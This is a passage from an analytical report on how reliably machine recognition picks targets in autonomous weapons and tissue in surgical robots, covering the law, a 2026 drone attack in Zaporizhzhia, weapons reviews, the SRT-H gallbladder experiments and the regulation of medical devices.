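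The ICRC also argues that using a weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blindly, and that the law already prohibits this as indiscriminate. The argument is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after activation, since tests of the old weights give little evidence of how the new ones will perform. It is less convincing for a network with fixed weights, because engineers can measure how often it is wrong even if nobody can explain why it labelled a particular vehicle "tank".

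The ICRC doubts that probabilities are enough for complex swarms, whose behaviour depends on surroundings that the commander has to anticipate. But commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, because shells scatter around the aiming point. They can do this lawfully because they know how far the shells scatter, and that distance changes little between battlefields. Recognition error rates vary a great deal between places, as the drop in detectors' scores on unfamiliar streets showed, so a commander would need much better evidence before relying on one.

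### Comparing machines with soldiers

The legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller object that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier. They argue that the weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry, and also misread what they see.

A machine has one advantage in such cases, because it has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a man bend towards a rifle may have to shoot at once or risk being shot. A machine could wait another second to see whether the man picks the rifle up. If it waits too long, the army may lose only a machine. Since failing to act does less harm, under the threshold rule the weapon can be set to require a higher probability before it attacks. This advantage disappears if the weapon is protecting soldiers nearby, or if it is a drone in its last seconds of flight and has no time to wait.

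Showing that machines recognise lawful targets better than soldiers do would require error rates for both, measured on the same scenes. For driving, deaths per mile give at least a rough human baseline. A comparable figure for soldiers would have to count the times they fired at protected people and the times they rightly held back, and holding fire often leaves no record. Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence by showing soldiers and software the same footage, but the soldiers wouldn't feel the fear they feel in combat, and that fear is one reason to think machines would do better.

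The result also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that a weapon's own sensors and computers have far less capacity than a headquarters has available. A machine might outperform one exhausted soldier at a checkpoint and still do worse than a team that has watched a building for a week.

Whether autonomous weapons distinguish lawful targets better than soldiers do also depends on which weapons are meant. Most definitions call a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without human intervention, and Sari cites the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood among the writers who use this definition. It doesn't require the weapon to be sophisticated. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, for example, and they are clearly no better than soldiers at distinguishing targets.

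Sari's own argument is about legal duties and does not depend on machines being better than people. Military planners select targets in stages, starting with many candidates and removing those that fail operational or legal criteria. Even with an autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target, and the weapon usually does only the last step, finding a particular object that matches. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object it is.

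Nobody can complete the last of these before the weapon has found something. Sari therefore concludes that users cannot completely fulfil the duty when they activate the weapon, whereas the ICRC holds that they must make all the legal assessments by then. If the duty continues after activation, either a person must keep watching or the weapon's own matching must count as part of the verification. If the matching counts, the recognition software's error rate would help determine whether the user had done everything feasible.

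### Narrow targets in empty surroundings

The two sides come closest to agreeing about weapons used against a narrow type of target with few civilians nearby. According to Sari, the US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. It can search for, track and shoot at an incoming missile without operator input during the engagement. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where civilians are absent or kept out. Almost all of these weapons have a human supervisor who can intervene.

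A weapon needs little judgement at the moment of the strike if people have already chosen a category whose members are nearly all lawful targets, and a place with few other objects that could match it. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine with one that responds to utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger the second. Better image recognition would help little with the trucks, because soldiers and civilians may drive the same model.

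An area of sea described as empty must stay empty for as long as the weapon is active. A fishing boat can enter an area that was clear when the crew activated the weapon, and this becomes more likely the longer the weapon stays active. Landmines show what can happen without limits on time and place. A mine's trigger is very narrow, but a child can set it off as readily as a soldier, and it may keep working long after the fighting has moved elsewhere. States have banned or restricted many kinds of mine.

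The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to roughly the conditions in which militaries now use them, with limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians. Someone who believes machines could outperform soldiers might accept these limits today but reject them as permanent rules. Armies are already pushing against the limits by putting learned recognition into cheap drones and using them near towns.

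### The Zaporizhzhia attack

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, in the Hindustan Times, recounts a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Operators had launched the drone and about five others towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drone that killed them hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. The dead were Roman Karpiy, 48, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student.

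| Claim | Basis | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and flew without a pilot | Examination of the wreckage | Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators |
| Small consumer computers from two drones held readable code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack | Examination of the wreckage | Ukrainian investigators and officials |
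| The drone chose its own target, most likely propane tanks | Inference | The New York Times |
| This was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting | Expert assessment | Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute |

The physical evidence supports the claim that nobody was steering the drone at the end. On both sides, an operator usually finds and marks a target, and software takes over for the last seconds of the flight. According to the investigation, this drone's operators marked no target and left it to find something in a category it had learned. An independent examination would strengthen the findings, because Ukrainian officials held the wreckage and Ukraine is a party to the war.

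The choice of propane tanks is less certain. Code that names a drone's target categories does not show what the camera captured or which object the software selected in the last seconds. Investigators of the Tempe crash could trace the error step by step because they had a record of how the car's object labels changed, but the published account of the Zaporizhzhia attack describes no such record.

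If the drone was aiming at the tanks, it may have recognised them correctly and then missed, so the deaths alone do not show that it mislabelled an object. But the statement that it missed depends on the same inference that the tanks were its target, so a recognition error is also possible. For example, the software might have mistaken something on or near the building for a tank.

According to the ICRC, such a weapon's performance depends on whether its target profile covers only military objectives, how well its sensors detect what they need to, how well its software works, and how accurately it strikes. On the most likely account, the strike was inaccurate. The target profile is also doubtful, because propane tanks at a petrol station normally serve civilians. They could be a military objective by use if the station was fuelling army vehicles and attacking the tanks offered a definite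 military advantage. Even a detector that recognised propane tanks perfectly could not determine whether those two conditions were met.

A lawful target would not have been enough to make the attack lawful. The people who launched the drone also had to consider who might be near the tanks and what would happen if it missed in a city.

### What Ukraine's guidance tests measured

Ukraine is developing its own drones with machine vision. In September 2026, its defence ministry tested whether drones could detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said that a person decides whether to use the technology and that the number of successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times.

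These reported criteria measure whether a drone finds and hits a vehicle that is there, which is closest to recall. They do not measure false positives. A drone that locked on to any moving vehicle, including a bus, could pass if the armoured vehicle was the only one on the test range. The tenfold rise does not measure false positives either, because it counts only successes. That count could rise simply because the army flew more drones, even if a larger share of them hit the wrong thing.

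The tests may still suit their purpose if a pilot has already identified the vehicle and judged it a lawful target. The software then mainly has to follow that vehicle, and the important error is switching to another one on the way. Testers could measure how often this happens by putting civilian vehicles close to the target. If the software chooses the target itself, the same test result is almost no guide to the danger to civilians.

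A manufacturer's claims can also omit how reliably a system tells lawful targets from other objects. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law says that its guidance product raises hit rates two to five times. A higher hit rate could mean fewer stray explosions, which would be a benefit in a city, but it would also make an attack on a wrongly chosen vehicle more likely to succeed.

### The law in late 2026

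No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them, as the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons confirmed in 2019. The convention bans or restricts weapons that governments consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and it is the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

The United States' Directive 3000.09 binds its defence department but is not international law. The latest version dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The directive does not ban such weapons. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, the policy aims to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and it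 requires an additional senior review of some systems before formal development and again before fielding.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. Hindustan Times, writing in October, mentions the order but no new text, so the content of any update is unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating rather than replacing. Gallego (2026), a US senator, was more concerned about testing, and asked the defence secretary what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing and verification.

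*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revised doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so this is compatible with the doctrine's statement about future warfare.

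Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts prepared what Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) calls "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch and other campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to turn these into a binding protocol. The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. A binding protocol is still possible.

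The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian and the Associated Press, says that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. It says that Russia obstructed tighter limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the two-year mandate a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to negotiate an instrument, as 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

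Any agreement that treats drones that choose their own targets differently from drones that follow a target chosen by a person will be difficult to enforce. Both kinds can have the same body, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in what the operator did before the strike. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the software because nobody had encrypted it, but in future cases it may be encrypted.

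### What a weapons review would need

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, a weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature must be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances. Reviewers of a weapon with learned recognition would need several kinds of evidence that a demonstration of successful hits cannot provide.

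Reviewers would first need the target category in plain words, with an argument that everything in it is a lawful target wherever and whenever the weapon may operate. "Tank" comes close to meeting this requirement, but "lorry" fails because lorries can be civilian, and image testing cannot change that. An argument that covers only lorries on one military road for one hour might succeed, but reviewers would then be approving the weapon only for that road and hour.

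Assessing such a weapon would also require a separate false-positive rate for each kind of protected object it is likely to meet. The maker of a weapon meant to attack one type of armoured vehicle might claim that it mistakes fewer than one tractor in 1,000 for that vehicle. To support this claim with 95% confidence, the maker would have to test the weapon on about 3,000 different tractors without an error, and on similar numbers of buses and ambulances. The test also has to include objects that the developers did not think of. The share of each kind of object should match the area of use, because when lawful targets are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most detections false.

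The risk of a wrongful attack depends on how many civilian vehicles the weapon passes as well as on its error rate. If it wrongly attacks 0.1% of civilian vehicles, and errors are independent, a flight that passes 20 of them has about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful attack. A flight that passes 200 has about an 18% chance. Restricting the area and duration of a flight can therefore reduce the danger as much as a large improvement in recognition. A review that approves a detector without these limits leaves out the number of civilian vehicles the weapon is likely to pass.

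Representative test data are harder to obtain for an autonomous weapon than for a kitchen robot. An army can rarely collect a random sample of scenes from enemy territory, and war changes those scenes through smoke, ruined buildings and improvised vehicle repairs. The ICRC adds that hacking and deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. An error rate from a test range is therefore probably an underestimate, and reviewers would also want results from a separate team that had tried to mislead the weapon.

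Reviewers also need evidence about what happens after recognition, including how far the weapon may land from its target, who could be there, and what the weapon does when it finds no target or is unsure. A flying explosive that abstains from attacking may still be dangerous because it has to come down. The ICRC proposes that a treaty require human supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapon and, where necessary, a means for it to destroy or neutralise itself.

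A review applies to one version of the software, and a memo on counter-drone weapons, signed in September by the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, illustrates the difficulty this creates. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For learned recognition, new weights should count as a material change, as should a move to a region with different vehicles. Under the memo, lawyers should also complete their reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, which may be enough time to read good test results but not to produce missing ones.

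Finally, somebody has to find out how often the weapon is wrong in use. This is hard because a strike may destroy the evidence and the attacker may never reach the site, and it is impossible if nobody plans to check. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring may still be planned. Without it, an army would have only test results to show how often the weapon is wrong,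 however long the weapon was in use.

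## Recognising tissue and instruments in surgery

A hospital can more easily find out than an army that a machine was wrong, because the patient stays in its care and an injured duct or forgotten needle usually causes symptoms eventually. Recognising an object also goes further towards deciding how to treat it in surgery than in war. A lorry can become a military objective when soldiers use it, but what counts as an artery doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The difficulty in surgery is telling the artery from another tube when both are wet and half covered in fat.

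### Ducts, arteries and tumours

Researchers often test surgical robots on gallbladder removal, or cholecystectomy. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons in the United States perform the operation more than 750,000 times a year. Two tubes lead to the gallbladder: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. The surgeon closes each tube with metal clips and cuts it between the clips.

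Confusing the two tubes may do little harm, because both have to be cut. The dangerous mistake is to cut the common bile duct, the main channel from the liver to the gut, which lies close by and can look like the cystic duct. To avoid this, surgeons first clear the area until they reach the critical view of safety, in which fat and fibrous tissue no longer cover the tubes, the lower part of the gallbladder is free of the liver, and exactly two tubes run into the gallbladder.

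A surgeon removing a tumour wants to take out all of it and little else, but diseased and healthy tissue may have the same colour and texture at the tumour's edge, and a camera records only the surface.

Soft tissue also stretches when an instrument pulls it, moves as the patient breathes, and disappears under blood or under smoke from instruments that cut with heat. Penza, Koskinopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, warn that hidden anatomy, changing light, deformation and differences between patients can all make systems developed on controlled data perform worse. They describe an experiment in which Neri and colleagues tested methods for aligning a 3D model of an organ, made before the operation, with the part visible to the camera. The methods worked well while the organ kept roughly its original shape, but lost accuracy when it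 deformed more. A robot that relied on such a model could place a hidden vessel where it was before the surgeon moved the organ.

### Labels that experts dispute

Labelling tissue, unlike labelling a cup, takes an expert, and experts disagree. Suppose two surgeons judge whether 100 pictures show the critical view of safety, and they disagree on 20. One of them must be wrong about each of those 20, so their error rates average at least 10%. If a tester treats the answers of a surgeon with a 10% error rate as correct, a perfect network will appear to be wrong 10% of the time, and a network that has learned to repeat the surgeon's mistakes will score better.

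Combining several surgeons' labels makes them more reliable, unless the surgeons share a misconception. For tumours, a pathologist can give a more trustworthy label by examining the tissue under a microscope. But this can only happen after the tissue is removed, and someone then has to match each sample to the right spot in the video.

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent networks that recognise anatomy. Some outline the region around the cystic duct pixel by pixel and judge whether the view is safe. Others predict each condition of the critical view from a still image, and their developers report that human raters differ. Networks working almost in real time match or outperform most human raters on certain structures, but they can miss anatomy that is persistently obscured.

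These results are promising for showing warnings on the surgeon's screen. They are weaker evidence for using the networks in a robot that cuts, because a network can do well over a whole video and still fail in the few seconds when blood covers the duct. Pescio and colleagues also report that networks developed at one hospital may do worse at another, or with different equipment.

### Six levels of autonomy

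Surgical researchers often grade autonomy on a scale modelled on the one for cars. It runs from level 0, fully manual control, to level 5, complete autonomy, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains. Definitions of the levels in between vary, but are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the robot does | Who recognises the tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | The surgeon |
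| 1 | Steadies, guides or limits the surgeon's movements | Mostly the surgeon |
| 2 | Carries out one task that the surgeon has chosen | The surgeon picks the target, and the robot has to find and follow it |
| 3 | Plans a series of steps and carries them out under supervision | The robot, while the surgeon checks |
| 4 | Makes most of the decisions in an operation | The robot, with a surgeon available |
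| 5 | Performs the whole operation | The robot |

Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to Pescio and colleagues. The best-known, the da Vinci, has more than 10,000 units in hospitals. A surgeon at a console watches a magnified 3D picture and moves the instruments inside the patient with two hand controls, so the robot does not need to recognise an artery. Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues (2026) report in *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* that the newest model, the da Vinci 5, lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments push and pull. This may help surgeons tell firm tissue from soft, but they still do the recognising. Nordqvist (2026) found the same division of work in hospitals in September 2026, in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*.

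Penza and colleagues describe an orthopaedic robot that fits level 1. It uses cameras to locate the surgeon's tool and resists when the tool is about to cross a set boundary. Some robots go further with hard tissue, and have milled bone in patients since the 1990s by following a plan that a surgeon approved from a scan. Bone keeps its shape, so the software can line up the scan with the patient and needs to recognise very little during cutting.

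News about surgical robots often leaves unclear who was in control. The American College of Surgeons describes experiments in which teleoperated humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs. In one operation, a humanoid worked beside a human surgeon, and in another, two humanoids worked together. People decided what to cut, and the operations tested whether a general-purpose body can handle surgical instruments. In a heart valve project described by Penza and colleagues, the researchers implanted a valve in an animal by remote control but tested AI-guided positioning only in an artificial model.

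As of late 2026, there seems to be no published trial in which a robot used learned recognition to clip or cut the soft tissue of an internal organ in a living patient. The evidence comes from animals, dead tissue and plastic models.

### STAR and marked tissue

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together two ends of bowel in live pigs, first in open surgery and later through small incisions, in a study published in 2022. Stitching bowel is a demanding test of a robot's movement because the stitches must be close and even enough to prevent leaks. According to Pescio and colleagues, early experiments of this kind showed that a supervised robot can match or surpass experts in precision and consistency.

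STAR's designers made recognition much easier by marking the tissue, so the software did not have to find the edge of the bowel in an ordinary image. The marks glowed in near-infrared light, and an endoscope (a camera on a thin tube) combined that light with 3D measurements, as *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains. The software planned its stitches from the marks and followed hand-written rules for moving from one stage to the next.

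The experiments are therefore good evidence that a robot can sew moving, living tissue once people have shown it where to stitch. But they used only a handful of animals, which is too few to establish that failures are rare.

### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

A later system, SRT-H, works from ordinary colour video without marks on the tissue. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) tested it outside the body on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before. It clipped and cut both tubes on all eight without human correction.

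The system has two networks trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Every three seconds, the first processes the five latest endoscope images and selects an instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also estimates whether something has gone wrong and, if so, replaces that instruction with a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network turns the instruction it receives into about two seconds of movement.

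Hansen and colleagues list the 17 steps in the demonstrations. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right. Each of these eight clips and cuts requires the robot to find the correct tube. The remaining eight steps return the instrument to its starting position after each clip or cut.

The robot corrected its own small errors about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the clip applier missing a tube, the grasper missing the gallbladder, and the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once before the first network redirects it to one. In the last case, the robot failed to separate two objects, but the error was corrected before the clip closed.

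*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports how often the first network was right.

| Output | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Next step | 97% |
| Whether a correction is needed | 95% |
| Which of 18 corrections to make | 70% |

A robot can succeed with a network that picks the wrong correction 30% of the time, because it looks again three seconds later and can undo a bad movement. But it can't undo a cut, so the most useful figure for safety would be the error rate just before the scissors close, which these averages don't show.

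### What people did for the robot

The success depended on much human preparation. In the procedure Hansen and colleagues describe for the training data, people first dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. They had already done the most dangerous part of the recognition, separating the two tubes from everything else. A third robot arm held the gallbladder still and nearly vertical, the camera did not move, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. During the test, people also reloaded clips and changed tools.

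The instructions named the tubes by position. The left tube is typically the cystic duct and the right one the artery, so a network could follow the instructions without learning any visible difference between a duct and an artery. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of specimens because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. If Kim and colleagues chose the eight test specimens in the same way, the experiment did not test such cases. A robot that could only distinguish left from right on prepared tissue could have produced the same result, so the experiment does not establish the claim that Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, made to Reuters that the work leads to robots that "truly understand surgical procedures".

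The training data are also less varied than their size suggests. They include more than 18,000 demonstrations but only 34 gallbladders, or about 530 demonstrations for each. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, repeated each step many times on the same tissue, using clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close. This teaches movement efficiently, including recovery from deliberate mistakes, but it gives the network only 34 arrangements of duct and artery to learn from.

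The researchers attached small cameras to SRT-H's instruments to help it judge depth, and they supported the tissue on a custom-made rack, so the statement in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* that SRT-H needed no special fixtures is true only by comparison with STAR. The article also notes that the dead tissue neither bled nor moved with breathing. In one extra trial, the researchers added red dye, and the robot still performed well although no training picture looked like that. The dye imitated the colour of blood, but blood from an open artery would also keep refilling the space around the tube and hide it.

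### How much eight successes can show

The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders, but eight attempts are too few to establish a low failure rate. Under the zero-failure formula, the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%, at 95% confidence, although the best estimate is much lower.

Counting steps instead of gallbladders gives the same upper limit on the failure rate of a whole operation. The robot completed 136 steps, 17 on each of 8 gallbladders, without a failure. If the steps are independent, the upper limit is 2.2% per step, or 31% for a 17-step operation. But the steps are not independent, because one badly placed tube would affect several of them.

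The number of operations needed to test a robot depends on how often surgeons make the same error. If surgeons seriously injured a bile duct in 3 of every 1,000 operations, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that its rate was no higher. These would have to include inflamed gallbladders and unusual anatomy about as often as surgeons encounter them. If 10% of patients had abnormal anatomy, a robot that failed on half of those patients and no others would fail in 5% of all operations, but a test that excluded abnormal anatomy would show no failures.

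A preliminary comparison found that SRT-H moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The extra time matters little if the result is safe. The comparison covered only movements on prepared tissue, so it cannot show which of the two is better at finding the duct in a living patient.

### From a plastic gallbladder to a real one

*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the tissue. The robot had to cut a tube that already carried three clips, without damaging anything else. The researchers trained three networks on 700 demonstrations with a phantom, an artificial gallbladder, then trained each again with 700 videos of real pig tissue added. The videos did not record how the robot had moved, so software estimated the movements from the images.

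Of the three networks in the table, ACT learned only from this material, while π0 had earlier training on general robot tasks and Gr00t-H had earlier training on surgical tasks. Each figure is the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Network | Training | Phantom | Normal real tissue | Abnormal real tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Phantom only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT | Phantom and videos | 17 | 14 | 10 |
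| π0 | Phantom only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | Phantom and videos | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Gr00t-H | Phantom only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Gr00t-H | Phantom and videos | 14 | 11 | 10 |

When trained only on the phantom, ACT succeeded in 80% of trials on the phantom and 15% on real tissue. Some failures were recognition errors, in which the scissors approached the wrong tube, and others were errors in estimating depth. Adding the videos improved all three networks on real tissue but made Gr00t-H slightly worse on the phantom. A maker who tested Gr00t-H only on the phantom would therefore have kept the version that did far worse on real tissue.

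Adding more phantom demonstrations did not help ACT on animal tissue either. In a second task, picking up a needle, doubling these demonstrations made the network better suited to the practice pad, where its successes rose from 17 to 19 out of 20, but its successes on pig liver and gallbladder fell from one to none.

In the abnormal cases, the duct and artery were swapped or not fully dissected. ACT's successes dropped from 14 in 20 trials to 10 in 20, as expected if it relied partly on position. But with so few trials, chance could explain the difference. The true success rate behind the 14 successes could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

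These results don't contradict the eight successes of SRT-H. That system trained on far more real tissue and had a second network to correct its mistakes. Chen and colleagues also counted a trial as a failure if it took more than 40 seconds or if the observer stopped it because damage looked likely. But their experiment shows how quickly performance can fall when a system lacks one of SRT-H's advantages.

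### Naming and counting instruments

Instruments seem easier to recognise than tissue because they are rigid, a hospital knows which ones it owns, and people rarely disagree about the correct label. Recognising them matters because surgical teams sometimes leave a needle, sponge or clamp inside a patient. Staff count the items before and after the operation to prevent this, but in many confirmed cases they had recorded the final count as correct.

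Stoerzer, Xhemo and colleagues tested a system built for factory inspection in *Repurposing a commercial artificial intelligence vision platform for automated surgical instrument identification* (2026). They showed it 19 instruments and three suture items, one at a time, and repeated the set 100 times. The system named 2,036 of the 2,200 items correctly (92.5%). When the researchers put the items into a tray, it detected that something was there 99.1% of the time.

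Nearly all the naming errors were between items that look almost alike.

| Item shown | Correct out of 100 | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Very fine suture needle | 64 | The same suture with two needles (28) |
| Coarse toothed forceps | 75 | Forceps without teeth (21) |
| Fine dissecting clamp | 82 | Mosquito clamp (11) |
| Microsurgical forceps | 84 | Forceps without teeth (8) |
| Utility scissors | 86 | Coarse utility scissors (14) |

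The system identified six items correctly every time, including the coarse utility scissors, so its only error between the two kinds of scissors was to label the other kind as utility scissors. Toothed forceps have almost the same outline from above as forceps without teeth, so a second picture from the side could prevent many of the errors between them. A robot that hands instruments to a surgeon could turn the forceps to get this side view before identifying them.

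The system named 92.5% of individual items correctly, but it named all 22 correctly in only 24 of the 100 rounds. The conditions were also about as easy as possible, with clean, dry items on a white background. The developers had trained the software on pictures of these same 22 items, so the test does not show how well it would label another manufacturer's forceps. Stoerzer and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on performance during an operation.

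They argue that, for preventing forgotten items, detecting that an item is present matters more than identifying its exact type. This is reasonable, but every item in the experiment was really there, so the experiment could measure how often the system missed items but not how often it reported absent ones as present. At the final count, reporting an absent clamp as present is the dangerous error, since the clamp may be inside the patient, while missing an item that is there leads to a recount. At the first count, a miss is dangerous too, because nobody will later look for an item that never entered the list.

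Recounts could be frequent, because the system missed 19 items in 100 trays and so would have set off a false alarm on up to 19 of them. If an item were really missing in one operation in 1,000, staff could face about 190 false alarms for every real one. Hospitals can partly avoid the recognition problem by using sponges with a barcode or radio tag, which a scanner can detect without relying on the sponge's appearance.

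### What regulators ask for

Regulators assess a medical device for a stated use, and that use determines what its recognition system must achieve. In the United States, the makers of many surgical robots brought them to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the robots were substantially equivalent to an earlier device. A robot that decided for itself which tube to cut would have no close predecessor, so its maker would probably have to use either the FDA's route for new kinds of device or its strictest route, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In the European Union, an independent assessor (a notified body) examines the evidence for higher-risk devices, and the manufacturer must monitor them after they go on sale.

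Learned recognition is hard to regulate because new weights can change a device's behaviour without any visible change to the machine. The FDA lets a maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on videos from more hospitals, provided the new version misses no more ducts than the old one on a fixed set of test operations. A plan would not normally cover teaching a clip-placing robot to cut as well. Under European rules, the maker must likewise go back to the notified body for significant changes in design or purpose.

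The *SRT-H* project page suggests that surgeons' corrections should help the system keep improving. Regulators could assess this more easily if the maker retrained one central version than if every robot learned separately, as in the earlier example of household robots.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe the evidence medical AI needs before hospitals rely on it. They ask for tests at independent institutions, studies that follow new patients forward in time, and consecutive enrolment of representative patients. Consecutive enrolment would prevent researchers from leaving out the difficult tenth of gallbladders. They also want separate results for subgroups and continued monitoring after deployment. Their review mainly concerns diagnosis, but its requirements also suit a robot that has to identify a duct before cutting it.

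### One task at a time

A robot needs far more reliable recognition for a whole operation than for a single task. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 17 succeed in 84% of operations. For 99% of operations to succeed, each step has to succeed 99.94% of the time. A whole operation also includes the dissection that people did for SRT-H, and the robot encounters more kinds of tissue that it could confuse.

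A robot with one narrow task has fewer things to recognise. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose one of a surgical assistant's jobs, grasping the loose thread after each stitch and pulling it out of the way. They trained four networks on 160 demonstrations with a cheap robot arm and a silicone pad. Working alone, the networks caught the thread in 50–75% of trials, and most failures came from errors in estimating its distance. When the best network assisted a surgeon who was sewing, the pair completed 92% of the stitches.

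The two results come from different tests, so the gap between 75% and 92% does not measure how much the surgeon helped. But the task suits an imperfect robot because a miss does little harm. The surgeon can offer the thread again, and the robot never has to decide what to cut.

The surgeon can also take over the most important recognition tasks. Krieger told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could stop it and finish the operation by hand. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* gives STAR as an example of another approach, in which control shifts between surgeon and robot according to the software's confidence. Penza and colleagues consider it essential that robots detect when they have too little information to act. Both proposals depend on confidence scores that remain calibrated in blood and smoke, because a high score for the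 wrong duct would not trigger a handover to the surgeon.

Stopping the robot also takes time. A surgeon watching the screen could probably halt an arm drifting towards the wrong tube, but might not react before the scissors closed. Surgeons can often remove a misplaced clip, so it would make sense to let the robot place clips under supervision and require approval before each cut. That would mean two pauses in the procedure SRT-H performed. The approval is useful only if the surgeon can see which tube lies between the blades, so the robot has to keep the view clear for the surgeon as well as for its own network.

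## When measured reliability justifies trust

Even if a gallbladder robot passed every test a regulator could ask for and cut the wrong duct less often than surgeons do, a hospital would still have to decide whether to let it cut without a surgeon's approval. A low error rate is the best reason to allow this, but it may not be enough when an error can kill or injure.

### The argument from fewer injuries

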